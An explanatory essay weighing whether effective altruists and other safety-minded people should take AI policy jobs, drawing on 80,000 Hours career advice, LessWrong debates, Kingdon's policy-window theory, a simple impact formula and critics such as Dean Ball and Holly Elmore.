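# Whether effective altruists should enter AI policy: the arguments and the evidence

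## The argument and the background it needs

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can with their money and careers. It took shape about fifteen years ago, has no leader, and works on several causes, including global health, animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has for years received much more money (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026). He spoke while the Trump administration and parts of Silicon Valley were attacking the movement.

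Some effective altruists think that reducing the risk from AI depends partly on government. They argue that governments will intervene in AI regardless, so people who understand the danger should take jobs where they can improve that intervention. Critics answer that such people will have little influence, do harm, or provoke a backlash. The dispute extends beyond EA because many people who prioritize preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI (the "safety-minded") do not belong to the movement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was a key figure in the movement's early days but now keeps his distance from it.

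The worry starts from how developers make AI systems. They train a large network on data and then test what it does, rather than programming its behaviour directly. Tests can miss situations, and these gaps get more dangerous as systems get more capable. "Alignment" is the work of making a system pursue what people intend. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who hold one of the bleakest views in the field, argue in *The Problem* that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They also cite a milder statement, endorsed by many senior AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other safety-minded people worry more about someone using AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, or about conflict between states.

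For a while this worry led few people towards government. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that most people working on AI safety thought only research was useful and that even outreach to elites should wait. They reasoned that nobody knew how to make AI safe, so there was little to ask a government for, and that regulation might restrict ethical developers while bad actors carried on. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of EA, came to a different view. Its *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) argues that a significant number of people should build expertise for American policy work on AI's long-term effects and catastrophic risks. By November 2025, the organisation was telling readers in *The US AI policy landscape* that the US government may be the single most important actor in how AI develops.

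### Who drafts and who decides

"AI policy" covers a lot of jobs, and few of them come with the power to decide anything. In the United States they divide roughly like this:

| Role | What the holder does | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | Votes on laws and the budget, questions officials | Yes, by vote |
| Staffer in a member's personal office | Briefs the member, drafts bills and letters, covers many subjects at once | No |
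| Committee staffer | Prepares hearings, drafts and amends bills before the committee votes | No |
| Career agency official | Writes and enforces rules, awards research money, tests AI models | Some, within the law and superiors' orders |
| Political appointee | Leads an office or advises its leader on the president's behalf | Often, at senior level |
| Fellow | Works in a host office for a fixed term, often on an outside funder's money | Rarely |
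| Think-tank researcher | Develops proposals and briefs officials and staff | No |
| Lobbyist or advocate | Presses a case on policymakers, rallies constituents | No |

Drafting can still matter a great deal. Every federal bill has to pass through a committee, whose members can amend it in a session called a markup, or kill it. The staff who prepare the markup have more direct influence over a bill than most other congressional staff, so *The US AI policy landscape* ranks committees above personal offices. It also ranks the Senate above the House, and the majority party above the minority. Beginners have much less influence. A congressional intern spends much of the day answering phones, though a strong performer can reach an influential job in two or three years.

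In the executive branch, the people who draft a rule sometimes come close to deciding the policy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules on which products American firms may not sell abroad and to whom, and a few words in such a rule can determine whether it covers a particular AI chip. This is why 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* claims that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. But officials' influence has limits. About 4,000 political appointees serve across the executive branch, and they usually leave when power changes hands. They make up roughly a tenth of the White House's some 2,000 staff, but both appointees and career officials there have to advance the administration's policies even when they disagree. A safety-minded person in the White House can therefore help improve a policy the president wants, but has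 very little power over policies he doesn't want.

Think tanks and lobbyists try to influence decisions that other people make. Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, thought that most think tanks would fail most of the time if anyone judged them by whether governments carried out their proposals. Think tanks also influence policy by supplying staff, since a new administration hires heavily from those that share its outlook. A commenter on *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, a LessWrong post on the value of such careers, pointed out that lobbyists also connect lawmakers to experts, which takes money and years of becoming known to both groups.

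In Britain, ministers decide, permanent civil servants draft for them, Parliament votes on legislation, and special advisers are the closest equivalent to American political appointees. The choice of post matters in both countries, and advocates of policy careers accept this, as the title of 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) shows.

### The exchange between Tyre and Shah

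The argument for entering policy has a narrow form, and it comes from a sceptic. LessWrong is an online forum about rationality and AI risk whose users overlap heavily with EA. In late 2019 Eli Tyre asked there what he should read about AI policy, by which he meant action by governments, the American one above all, that bears on existential risk from AI. He could think of very few things a government might do that would help with the core problems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was surprised, and listed four:

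- paying for safety research;
- building aligned AI themselves;
- passing laws against a race to the bottom between companies, for instance a ban on deploying any system above a set amount of computing power until reviewers have assessed the chance that it will work against humanity;
- monitoring, for instance through a board of investigators that examines every maker of powerful AI once a year.

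Shah had no concrete plan that he wanted a government to start on immediately, but he expected such plans to appear as people learned more.

Tyre replied that governments can generally help only after researchers have solved the hard part of alignment, and that before then they are more likely to do harm. He argued that a government acts sensibly only when there is a clear standard of good and bad that everyone knows and can check. AI safety had no such standard, and its own experts disagreed about which research was promising. He doubted that officials could even pick promising batteries for electric cars, though he made an exception for DARPA and IARPA, the American defence and intelligence research agencies, which start many projects and end most of them. A frightened legislature that compromised on a law it half understood would, he thought, put "semi-random obstacles" in the way of the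 technical experts working on the problem.

Tyre made the career argument in a parenthesis, in the middle of his case against government help. He wrote that governments are on course to interfere in the development of powerful AI, and that involving effective altruists is likely to make the interference "smaller and saner". If that was the plan, he was sympathetic to it. He was about 60 to 75% confident in his overall case against government help.

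He could foresee policy having a major impact in only two situations. The more ordinary one is a commons problem, which requires three conditions. Many projects must advance roughly in step, with none racing ahead of the rest of the world (a "non-local takeoff"). There must be a solution to alignment that everyone knows works. And that solution must be burdensome enough to tempt developers to cut corners. Governments could then tax or outlaw unaligned systems, as they might tax pollution. The usual problem is that the tax has to be global, and free riders gain by evading it.

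Tyre thought the case failed if any one of the conditions was missing. If one project gets far ahead, officials cannot manage it better than the people who lead the field. The state might take it over, as in the Manhattan Project, but then the technical team and top military leaders would have the influence. If no proven solution exists, the law cannot distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones and can only ban them all, which he considered a non-starter. If safe systems can compete well on their own, a law is unnecessary.

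In his other, extreme situation, a global coalition builds safe AI together, outlaws advanced AI everywhere else and monitors the world's computing hardware to enforce the ban. He said this might be good but was totally implausible given the world as it was.

Tyre also listed what might change his mind:

- clear standards for aligning AI are on the way (this would move him only part of the way);
- the world is heading for one of his two situations;
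- verified alignment techniques will exist and developers will not use them by default, perhaps because companies are more reckless than he supposed;
- governments are much more competent than he believed, or will become so in time;
- the effective altruists going into policy mean to make the government's reaction smaller and saner, rather than to push for positive initiatives, and are well coordinated about it;
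- if one project does race ahead, its leaders do not care about alignment, or do not care about humanity as a whole.

Shah contested most of this. He said governments do not need to judge research themselves because they can ask experts to allocate the money, as funders commonly do. A government can also afford to run a safe system that is too expensive to compete. He thought a ban was more feasible than Tyre did. If humanity were justifiably 90% confident that AI above some threshold would kill everyone, he argued, each country would want the ban out of self-interest, whereas with climate change each country does best if it keeps emitting while the others stop. He saw too little evidence on either side to conclude that the world's most powerful actors were not worth thinking about.

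The question of standards matters most for the career argument. Shah held that telling whether a system is safe is decidedly easier than making one safe, and that regulators could err on the side of caution. Their standard might be never to build systems of a certain type. He admitted that this was mostly intuition. Tyre had, in effect, already answered him by arguing that if nobody knows how to do the review well, it is security theatre.

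Later legislation suggests that Tyre was too restrictive. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, protects whistleblowers at leading AI companies, requires reports of safety incidents and makes large developers publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risk, according to *The US AI policy landscape*. An official can enforce a duty to publish a plan without knowing which plans are good. But somebody eventually has to judge the plans, and Tyre's doubt still applies to that task.

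### "Smaller" and "stronger"

People who say they want better AI policy may want less intervention, with fewer and narrower rules. Or they may want stronger, better-designed intervention, with knowledgeable inspectors and binding duties on developers. Tyre endorsed entering policy only to reduce intervention. Much of the careers advice since then leans toward strengthening it. For someone worried about AI takeover, for example, *The US AI policy landscape* suggests work on mandatory safety evaluations before deployment, or on research funding to make AI systems more secure.

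"Saner" means different things under the two aims. Suppose a Senate committee takes up a bill like the one in Shah's list, which would bar companies from deploying any model above a computing threshold until reviewers had approved it. A staffer with the smaller aim concludes that no reviewer can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so she tries to cut the review, raise the threshold or give the law an expiry date. Her colleague with the stronger aim agrees that reviewers can't yet do this, but tries to fix the problem with money for testers, powers to inspect and penalties for firms that hide results. Both could believe they had made the bill saner. They would agree on some changes, such as tightening a definition so loose that it covered ordinary spreadsheet software. But on the main question they would be working against each other, and if effective altruists entered government in equal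 numbers on both sides, much of their effort would cancel out. This is presumably why Tyre insisted on coordination.

This kind of coordination is hard for outsiders to verify because it depends on people saying what they are there to do. In *All of Eli Tyre's Comments + Replies*, Tyre describes talking with a number of EA-aligned or similarly worried people in and around policy jobs. He guessed that many of them, if asked point-blank about the risk of an AI takeover, would give an answer that implied less risk than they privately believed there was. He said he had no specific evidence for this guess.

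Some writers would pursue the two aims at different times. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent EA proponent who now works at Anthropic, wrote in *How major governments can help with the most important century* that most of the ways governments could get involved in AI made him nervous. He thought governments were "stickier" than companies and found it harder to drop a rule that had stopped making sense. He also feared that they would think mainly about beating other countries to powerful AI and too little about a danger they all share. So he advised them to avoid premature action and, meanwhile, to hire and train people who take the largest risks seriously. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue more strongly for building capacity early, because governments that start only once the risks and benefits are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. On this view,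 a safety-minded official should resist most detailed rules now while helping the government become able to write good ones. This compromise is attractive, but it assumes that an agency with new staff and new powers will wait to use them.

### Four premises

In either form, the case for entering policy rests on four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Governments will intervene in AI anyway. Laws, executive orders and budgets show whether they have intervened. "Anyway" is harder to establish, because safety-minded people were campaigning for some of those measures. The telling cases are the ones where they were absent, or where officials plainly acted for other reasons, such as fraud or military rivalry.

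2. Who holds the posts changes what governments do. Field experiments can test part of this: researchers pick at random which officials receive some information or a visit, then compare what the officials do. Statistical studies can follow staff and lobbyists as they change jobs, and historical cases can show how an adviser's view became a decision, or failed to. Weaker evidence circulates widely. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a post from April 2025, holds up the campaign group ControlAI, which emailed British MPs and Lords cold, got 60 meetings and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement on taking extinction risk from AI seriously. That counts against anyone who thought politicians would not listen. It does not show that a signature changed any decision, and it concerns visitors, who may have more or less effect than staff.

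3. Safety-minded people change it for the better. No experiment can settle this alone, because someone first has to say what "better" is, and a staffer who toughens a bill succeeds by the stronger aim and fails by the smaller one. What can help is the record of earlier experts in government, where later events showed whether their advice was sound, and the shorter record of safety-minded officials in AI. Karnofsky gave a reason for modesty here: even a very influential person finds it much harder to predict what a government will finally do than what a company will.

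4. The gain exceeds the costs. The costs include bad rules, political backlash and whatever the person would have achieved in another career. Surveys and the behaviour of opponents bear on the backlash, and past mistakes bear on the bad rules. No study can add all of this up in a common unit, so some of the answer will always be judgement.

People who want governments to intervene less in AI need it to be true that governments will intervene "anyway", because otherwise an influx of worried staff would mostly draw governments' attention to AI. The argument for stronger intervention doesn't require this, since there is most to change in a government that would otherwise stay out. It depends much more on the claim that safety-minded people know what a good rule looks like, which is where Tyre and Shah disagreed.

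## Why one person in a government post might matter

About three million people work in the executive branch of the US government. One of them might still change what it does about AI if she understands something her colleagues don't, if she writes the text they approve, or if she is already in the job during the few weeks when a decision is being made.

### Knowledge and drafting

Elected officials cover dozens of subjects and rely on specialists, but few people in government have specialized in AI. Senior government staff told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to find experienced AI people to hire. 80,000 Hours also heard of people with scientific backgrounds who became responsible for important issues outside their field because colleagues assumed they knew the most about anything technical.

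In May and June 2023, a researcher from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cold-emailed congressional offices and held about 50 to 70 meetings with staffers. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, reports that staffers asked the researcher what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced systems. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or helping to lead someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to advance a bill. These figures probably overstate the interest in Congress, since he met only people who had agreed to see him, and he noted that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors. Staffers may also know more about AI now, since they have had three more years to learn.

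Expertise is more useful when the expert also writes the rules. 80,000 Hours uses the opioid epidemic to show the harm done when policy gets the details wrong. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022. The example gives less support than it seems to for putting experts in government, because a drafter who knew everything about prescription opioids would still have written much the same law unless she foresaw where the threat would move. An AI specialist in a committee office faces the same difficulty with a technology that changes faster.

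Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, is an example of an individual drafter in AI policy. According to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, a September 2025 interview, he takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence is coming soon but thinks most current proposals for governing it are premature. So a person who shares much of the worry about AI safety can use a drafting role to keep regulation light. It is harder to say how much the plan would have differed under another writer, since any writer would have had to serve the same president.

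Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they seldom brought about remarkably good results and more often helped by preventing policies that would have done unintended harm. 80,000 Hours could not check these accounts, and people tend to remember their own part too favourably. If the pattern is real, it supports the "smaller and saner" aim that Tyre endorsed, because an official can spot an unworkable clause without knowing what the ideal law would be.

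### Policy windows

The argument about timing comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon built on the older "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon's version has three "streams": problems, policies (the proposals in circulation) and politics. A large change becomes likely when all three meet.

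Take an invented case, in which an AI agent shuts down the booking systems of several hospitals.

1. *The problem.* Officials have to see the outage as something government should fix, and someone has to say what kind of thing it is. If the trouble is weak hospital security, it calls for one law. If developers are releasing agents they can't control, it calls for another.
2. *The proposal.* A workable solution has to be available already. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so people may need to prepare solutions in advance.
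3. *The politics.* Policymakers need both a motive and an opportunity to act. A committee chair facing re-election in a district with one of the hospitals has the first. She has the second only if the legislative calendar leaves room.
4. *The coupling.* Somebody joins the three, by carrying a prepared proposal to an official who now wants one. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, describe them as the actors without whom the coupling would not be possible.

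All this can happen during a short period called the policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows for major change close before anyone uses them.

Akash's meetings fit the second step well. Many staffers asked whether he had draft legislation, and he concluded that he should have brought some, because people take a visitor who has a draft more seriously. He was also struck by how many points there are at which a bill can fail.

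*The US AI policy landscape* concludes from this that someone who starts learning the subject when the window opens may arrive too late. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about the meatpacking industry. Covid-19 turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight. The two laws show that Congress can act quickly, but not whether different staffers would have produced different legislation. Many people also regard the PATRIOT Act as a warning against legislating in a hurry.

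Kingdon's account also gives less support to taking a government post than its use in careers advice suggests. Zahariadis, in a passage Hudson quotes on his website, observes that entrepreneurs may not be policymakers themselves. A think-tank researcher with a good draft and the right contacts could do the coupling from outside. The insider's advantage is that she hears about the window sooner and can still change the text after outsiders' involvement has ended.

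Most scholars also apply the theory superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results, according to Cairney's (2017) *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*. After any reform, a historian can name a problem, a proposal and a favourable political mood, but it is much harder to predict which month or office will matter, and that is most of what someone choosing a job needs to know.

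### The case 80,000 Hours has made

*The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2019, called this career path high-risk and high-reward and said there was room for hundreds of people. It drew on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and various outside advisers and researchers. The 2023 revision explains the number of people. At least 20 senior offices would probably deal with advanced AI, and each could use someone who understood it. If a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, 200 people should start.

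To suggest how much an official might influence, 80,000 Hours divided the federal discretionary budget by the number of people at each level. This gives about $700,000 a year for each federal employee and $425 million for each political appointee. It offered the method only as a rough heuristic. An appointee and the staff below her cannot all control the same money, and many important decisions about AI would cost very little. In a second estimate, based on a very simple model of promotion, an employee in Washington would spend on average 6% of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the layer of managers just below the political appointees, although most would never get in and a few would stay for decades.

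In the same article, 80,000 Hours listed several conditions for success. The entrant must be in the right place at the right time and know what to do there. AI must have the potential to do great harm or good, and getting countries and companies to cooperate must be possible but not so easy that it would happen anyway. There must also be moments when a decision sets the course of later events. 80,000 Hours thought these conditions were unlikely to all hold, and concluded that the median person working on AI policy would have little social impact. It recommended the career anyway because the rare successes might be enormous. It also advised readers who could get a policy job at a leading AI company to prefer that to a similarly senior post in Washington, at least to begin with.

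Since then the advice has become more urgent. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, written after ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject, saw possible openings for policy but reported much uncertainty about which strategies would be best. By late 2025 *The US AI policy landscape* addressed readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years. It suggested that they choose a short master's degree over a doctorate, apply for fellowships that place people in government quickly, and consider congressional staff jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree.

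80,000 Hours writes on its current page about government work that even fairly junior people can make a big difference, because decision-makers often defer to experts. Yet it generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, since promotion to a senior one usually takes a long time. These claims are consistent only if "junior" means something like a legislative aide whom a senator consults on AI, not a new recruit in a large department.

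That page also rates government work as more likely to do inadvertent harm than most other careers in AI governance. Officials might tie AI safety to one political camp, making it easier for opponents to dismiss, give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is, or suppress a technology that would have been extremely beneficial. In the older article, 80,000 Hours also warned its own readers that when someone from a small community such as effective altruism behaves badly in government, it hurts others from that community who want to work there, and told them to avoid scheming of any sort.

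### Ngo and Pace on where impact comes from

The AI researcher Richard Ngo publicly debated policy careers in Berkeley with Ben Pace, who was sceptical of them. They used a format called "double crux", in which the two sides look for a claim that would change both their minds. They didn't find one that day, but they kept talking, and Ngo wrote up the result as *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*. Pace endorsed the wording of the disagreements, though Ngo admitted that he had given his own side more space. Pace said he had spent no more than 20 to 30 hours thinking about policy as a career.

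Pace based his view on heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Wealth is distributed this way, unlike human height. He thought the impact of small groups had become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, so ambitious people should put serious effort into strategies that usually fail but occasionally succeed on a huge scale. He considered AI policy a poor place to find such successes or learn to look for them.

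Ngo answered that success and impact are different things. If Facebook had not become the leading social network, MySpace would have, and if Newton had not developed his mathematics, Leibniz's version would still have existed. Modern markets pay enormous rewards for being slightly better than the runner-up, so founders' fortunes are weak evidence of how much difference they made. He also argued that unusual goals do not require unusual methods. A startup with a crazy idea should still raise money in the ordinary way, and people with a crazy-sounding concern about extinction can work through ordinary institutions such as governments, which drove the eradication of smallpox, the development of space technology and the creation of the internet.

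Ngo then described a scenario in which an adviser might come to matter. AI systems less capable than humans cause a political or economic shock, such as mass unemployment or large security breaches, and panicked governments turn to whoever looks competent. Ngo took the idea from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that what governments do in a crisis depends on the "ideas that are lying around". As an example, Ngo cited the influence of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, on Margaret Thatcher. The example supports preparing ideas more than taking government posts, because the institute worked from outside government.

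Ngo's point about MySpace also applies to his own argument. A frightened government will find advisers whether or not any effective altruist has spent years preparing. Preparing for the role therefore matters only if the adviser the government would otherwise have chosen is noticeably worse. Ngo mostly assumed this, though he may be right, since few people have worked on catastrophic risk from AI. He also conceded that his community did not yet know which interventions to recommend.

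Much of the disagreement was about AI rather than government. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical way to make AI safe, and he gave about even odds that most such solutions would still need careful oversight. Pace thought a solution was unlikely, but expected people to implement it well if one were found. Someone with Pace's beliefs should do technical research even if they are certain that officials listen to good advice. Ngo also expected AI to develop slowly enough to give advisers several decades to prepare, whereas some readers of 80,000 Hours now plan for three to five years.

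Rare, extreme outcomes can be bad as well as good, and small groups have sometimes changed the world for the worse. Ngo later gave this more weight, arguing in the talk *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) that a movement operating on a very large scale can no longer simply look for rare, huge successes, because it has to make sure its impact is positive.

### A formula for one post

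These arguments are easier to compare when they sit in one expression:

**net value = p × (d1 − d0) × V − c**

Here *p* is the chance that the post involves work on a decisive rule, meaning one that affects how the risk turns out. The entrant would improve that rule by a fraction *d1*, and the person who would otherwise hold the post would improve it by *d0*. *V* is the value of the rule, and *c* is what the entrant would have achieved in another career, in the same units as *V*.

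Suppose, using invented numbers, that the post has a one in ten chance of involving work on such a rule (*p* = 0.1). The entrant would make the rule 3% better and the likely replacement would make it 1% better, so *d1 − d0* = 0.02. If *V* is 1,000 and *c* is 0.5, the post contributes 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2, and subtracting *c* leaves +1.5. Each of the other rows below changes one of these numbers.

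| Case | p | d1 − d0 | V | c | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Post far from the decision | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Replacement nearly as good | 0.1 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Replacement slightly better | 0.1 | −0.01 | 1,000 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Excellent alternative career | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 3 | −1.0 |

Scarce knowledge in government lowers *d0*, control over drafting raises *d1*, and being in place when a policy window opens raises *p*. Ngo and Pace disagreed mostly about *V* and *c*. Pace expected people to implement a technical solution well without much help, which lowers *V*, and saw better opportunities elsewhere, which raises *c*.

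The term *d1 − d0* deserves the most suspicion because it alone can turn the first part of the expression negative. It is also the one that 80,000 Hours said it could not estimate, because it did not know how much extra concern about AI's long-term effects would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official. The term's sign also depends on whether the reader wants more or less intervention.

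Replaceability matters most in junior posts, where many similar graduates apply, the tasks are routine and a superior rewrites the work. Suppose a junior entrant would improve the rule by 1% and the next applicant would improve it by 0.9%. If we ignore the next applicant, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.5 = +0.5. If we count only the 0.1% difference between them, it falls to 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000 − 0.5 = −0.4. For an intern, that difference is close to zero.

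A junior post can still be worth taking because it may lead to a senior one. If the entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a post like the one in the starting case, as 80,000 Hours assumed, that adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and brings the total to −0.2. On these numbers, she would need a 20% chance to bring the total to zero. A fellowship can do better if the host office would otherwise have had nobody working on AI, because *d0* is then about zero. Akash and hath note that interns and fellows usually rank last in a congressional office but can have a lot of influence where a member trusts one of them as the expert on a subject. Most of that advantage disappears if the programme would otherwise have sent another safety-minded fellow.

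The formula's simplifications tend to overstate the entrant's impact. It multiplies the terms as if they were independent, but senior officials pay the most attention to the most valuable rules, so one drafter probably has the least freedom where *V* is highest. It also omits wider damage, such as a political backlash, which can reverse the result.

Many effective altruists would object that 1,000 is far too small a value for a rule that might help prevent extinction. With *V* at a million and *p* and *c* unchanged, the post breaks even if the entrant improves the rule by five millionths more than her replacement would. If she improves it by ten millionths more, the result is +0.5, and if she is worse by the same amount, it is −1.5. No experiment on officials could detect a difference that small, or even tell whether it was positive, so with the higher *V* the answer depends entirely on a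 guess.

A larger *V* may not help someone choose a career. If the alternative is technical research aimed at the same catastrophe, or a policy job at an AI company, then *c* rises along with *V*. Multiplying both by a thousand in the starting case turns +1.5 into +1,500 but doesn't change which job ranks higher.

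## How safety-minded officials could do harm

The worst outcome considered so far is that an entrant writes a slightly worse rule than the person who would otherwise have had the job. Many critics expect more damage. Some think government involvement makes AI more dangerous no matter who works in government. Others accept that governments have a role, but doubt that effective altruists should take the jobs or think they would achieve more elsewhere.

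### Feeding a race

The EA Forum post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that governments' incentives favour short-term and military goals, so involving them in AI encourages a race. A politician has to win an election within a few years. Preventing a catastrophe mostly benefits people who can't vote for her, including foreigners and people not yet born, and voters rarely reward anyone for a disaster that didn't happen. But a more capable model gives her country's army something it can use now.

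If this is right, a safety-minded staffer can do harm by being persuasive. Suppose she convinces a senator on the Armed Services Committee that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity. He may conclude that the United States has to get it before China does and ask for a bigger military AI budget, which would speed up the development she wanted to slow.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) tells the story of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish nuclear physicist. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the split, so a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. By confiding in colleagues, he set off Britain's atomic bomb project, though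 scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments and the British government might soon have heard about the chain reaction without him. He later left the Manhattan Project because he decided he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

Defenders of policy careers can say the same about AI. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued in 2025 that nobody could hope to keep the White House from noticing AI when Oprah, the Pope and Joe Rogan were all talking about it. He also thought modest rules were very unlikely to lead to nationalisation. When President Truman tried to seize the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped him. That precedent is less reassuring about an AI race, since a government can support one through contracts and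 subsidies without taking over any companies.

The objection therefore applies mostly to raising the alarm in offices that weren't paying attention, and much less to joining an office that is already racing and where nobody insists on tests.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to do far more, but they doubt that involvement helps by itself. They write in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* that the result depends on how and how soon governments act. In Washington they often met policymakers who thought the AI companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry told them regulation would fix the problem. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk rose. Politicians who talk about winning the race likewise assume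 that engineers will be able to control the system that wins it.

MIRI's impressions are from mid-2025, and opinion in Washington may have changed since. If MIRI is right, though, a staffer who gets a weak disclosure rule through Congress could make things worse, because both groups would be more confident that someone else was handling the danger. She could also do a lot of good by telling her committee plainly that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system.

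### Locking in an early design

MIRI's researchers worry that governments will act too late, but Dean Ball, the AI Action Plan's lead writer, worries more that they will act too early. He puts the probability of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but he told Robert Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that regulation "invites path dependency". Once a rule exists, companies and agencies organise themselves around it, and it becomes hard to replace with a better one.

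Ball sees several ways lawmakers could lock in a mistake. For example, they might focus on AI systems that escape human control when the real problem turns out to be a few companies with too much power. Rules that made it harder to release open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would then have weakened a possible counterweight to those companies. Ball admits that open-source models may turn out to be terrible, but he argues that nobody knows enough yet, and that imposing a guess on millions of people requires more confidence than betting on it privately.

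Safety-minded officials might also choose the wrong way to regulate. Ball expects thresholds based on computing power to become outdated, since developers may find other ways to make models more capable. He would rather regulate companies according to their spending on research and development, which they already track for tax purposes and have no reason to understate. Regulators would then act more like bank examiners, who continually review how a firm works, than like drug regulators, who approve each product.

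Building the wrong institution could do even more harm. Ball predicts that screenwriters, therapists and teachers' unions will use AI regulation to protect their jobs, and that such groups would capture a central AI regulator. A safety-minded official who spends years building a strong agency may therefore end up giving those groups more power. *Guide to SB 1047*, a LessWrong post about the California bill that Ball opposed in 2024, reports that he and the economist Tyler Cowen warned that new regulators look for things to regulate. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball objected that the bill would let unelected officials write vague safety guidelines and would make developers liable for major crimes that other people committed with their models.

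A year later he supported its successor, SB 53. The new "reasoning" models had impressed him, and the bill had also changed. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, it dropped liability for catastrophic harms and concentrated on transparency. Some critics still thought this went too far. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* compares a transparency proposal that Anthropic supported to an older state law that had made it hard for California to do much without long legal battles.

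Ball's own exceptions are the best argument against always waiting. He favours early action where the threat is well defined or a specific technical solution exists, as in biosecurity and cybersecurity, and he thinks transparency and whistleblower protection would help in almost any future. At the White House he worked on rules for companies that make synthetic DNA, which are supposed to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. If companies screen only orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), a determined buyer can order pieces of 49 from several companies and join them together. Ball accepts that screening can be evaded this way, but it still stops some people, and monitoring for outbreaks gives another chance to catch the rest.

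Green-Lowe replies more aggressively. His group's model bill would have created an office to revise its technical thresholds, and he argued that even a law that becomes obsolete protects people in the meantime. He also thought it made no sense to wait for the technology to settle when change is speeding up. This doesn't fully answer Ball's concern that an early law can block a better one. But Ball changed his position in about a year, so anyone who accepts his argument may not have long to wait before acting.

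Technical ignorance makes all of these mistakes more likely. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) warns that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval requirements could burden research and favour large companies without making products safe. It recommends closer collaboration between researchers and policymakers, which supports bringing technical people into government. But it doesn't specify which rules they should write, and it lists disclosure requirements among the possible dangers, while Ball considers them an easy win.

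### Softening the message to keep access

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the safety movement has relied far too much on working from inside. In a 2023 essay, she predicted that if the movement kept to technical research and quietly seeking influential government posts, AI companies would control the public story and the movement would gain little of the influence it hoped for. She argues that the companies don't need effective altruists and have little reason to do what they want, and that people who depend on the industry for a salary or access start to adopt its assumptions. She adds that ordinary people find it confusing when someone helps build a dangerous technology in order to protect them from it.

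When Joe Carlsmith, formerly of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, Elmore called him a "sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. Carlsmith had written that technology like Anthropic's had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, she also complained that effective altruists see themselves as a technocratic elite and would rather not do the humbler work of rallying the public.

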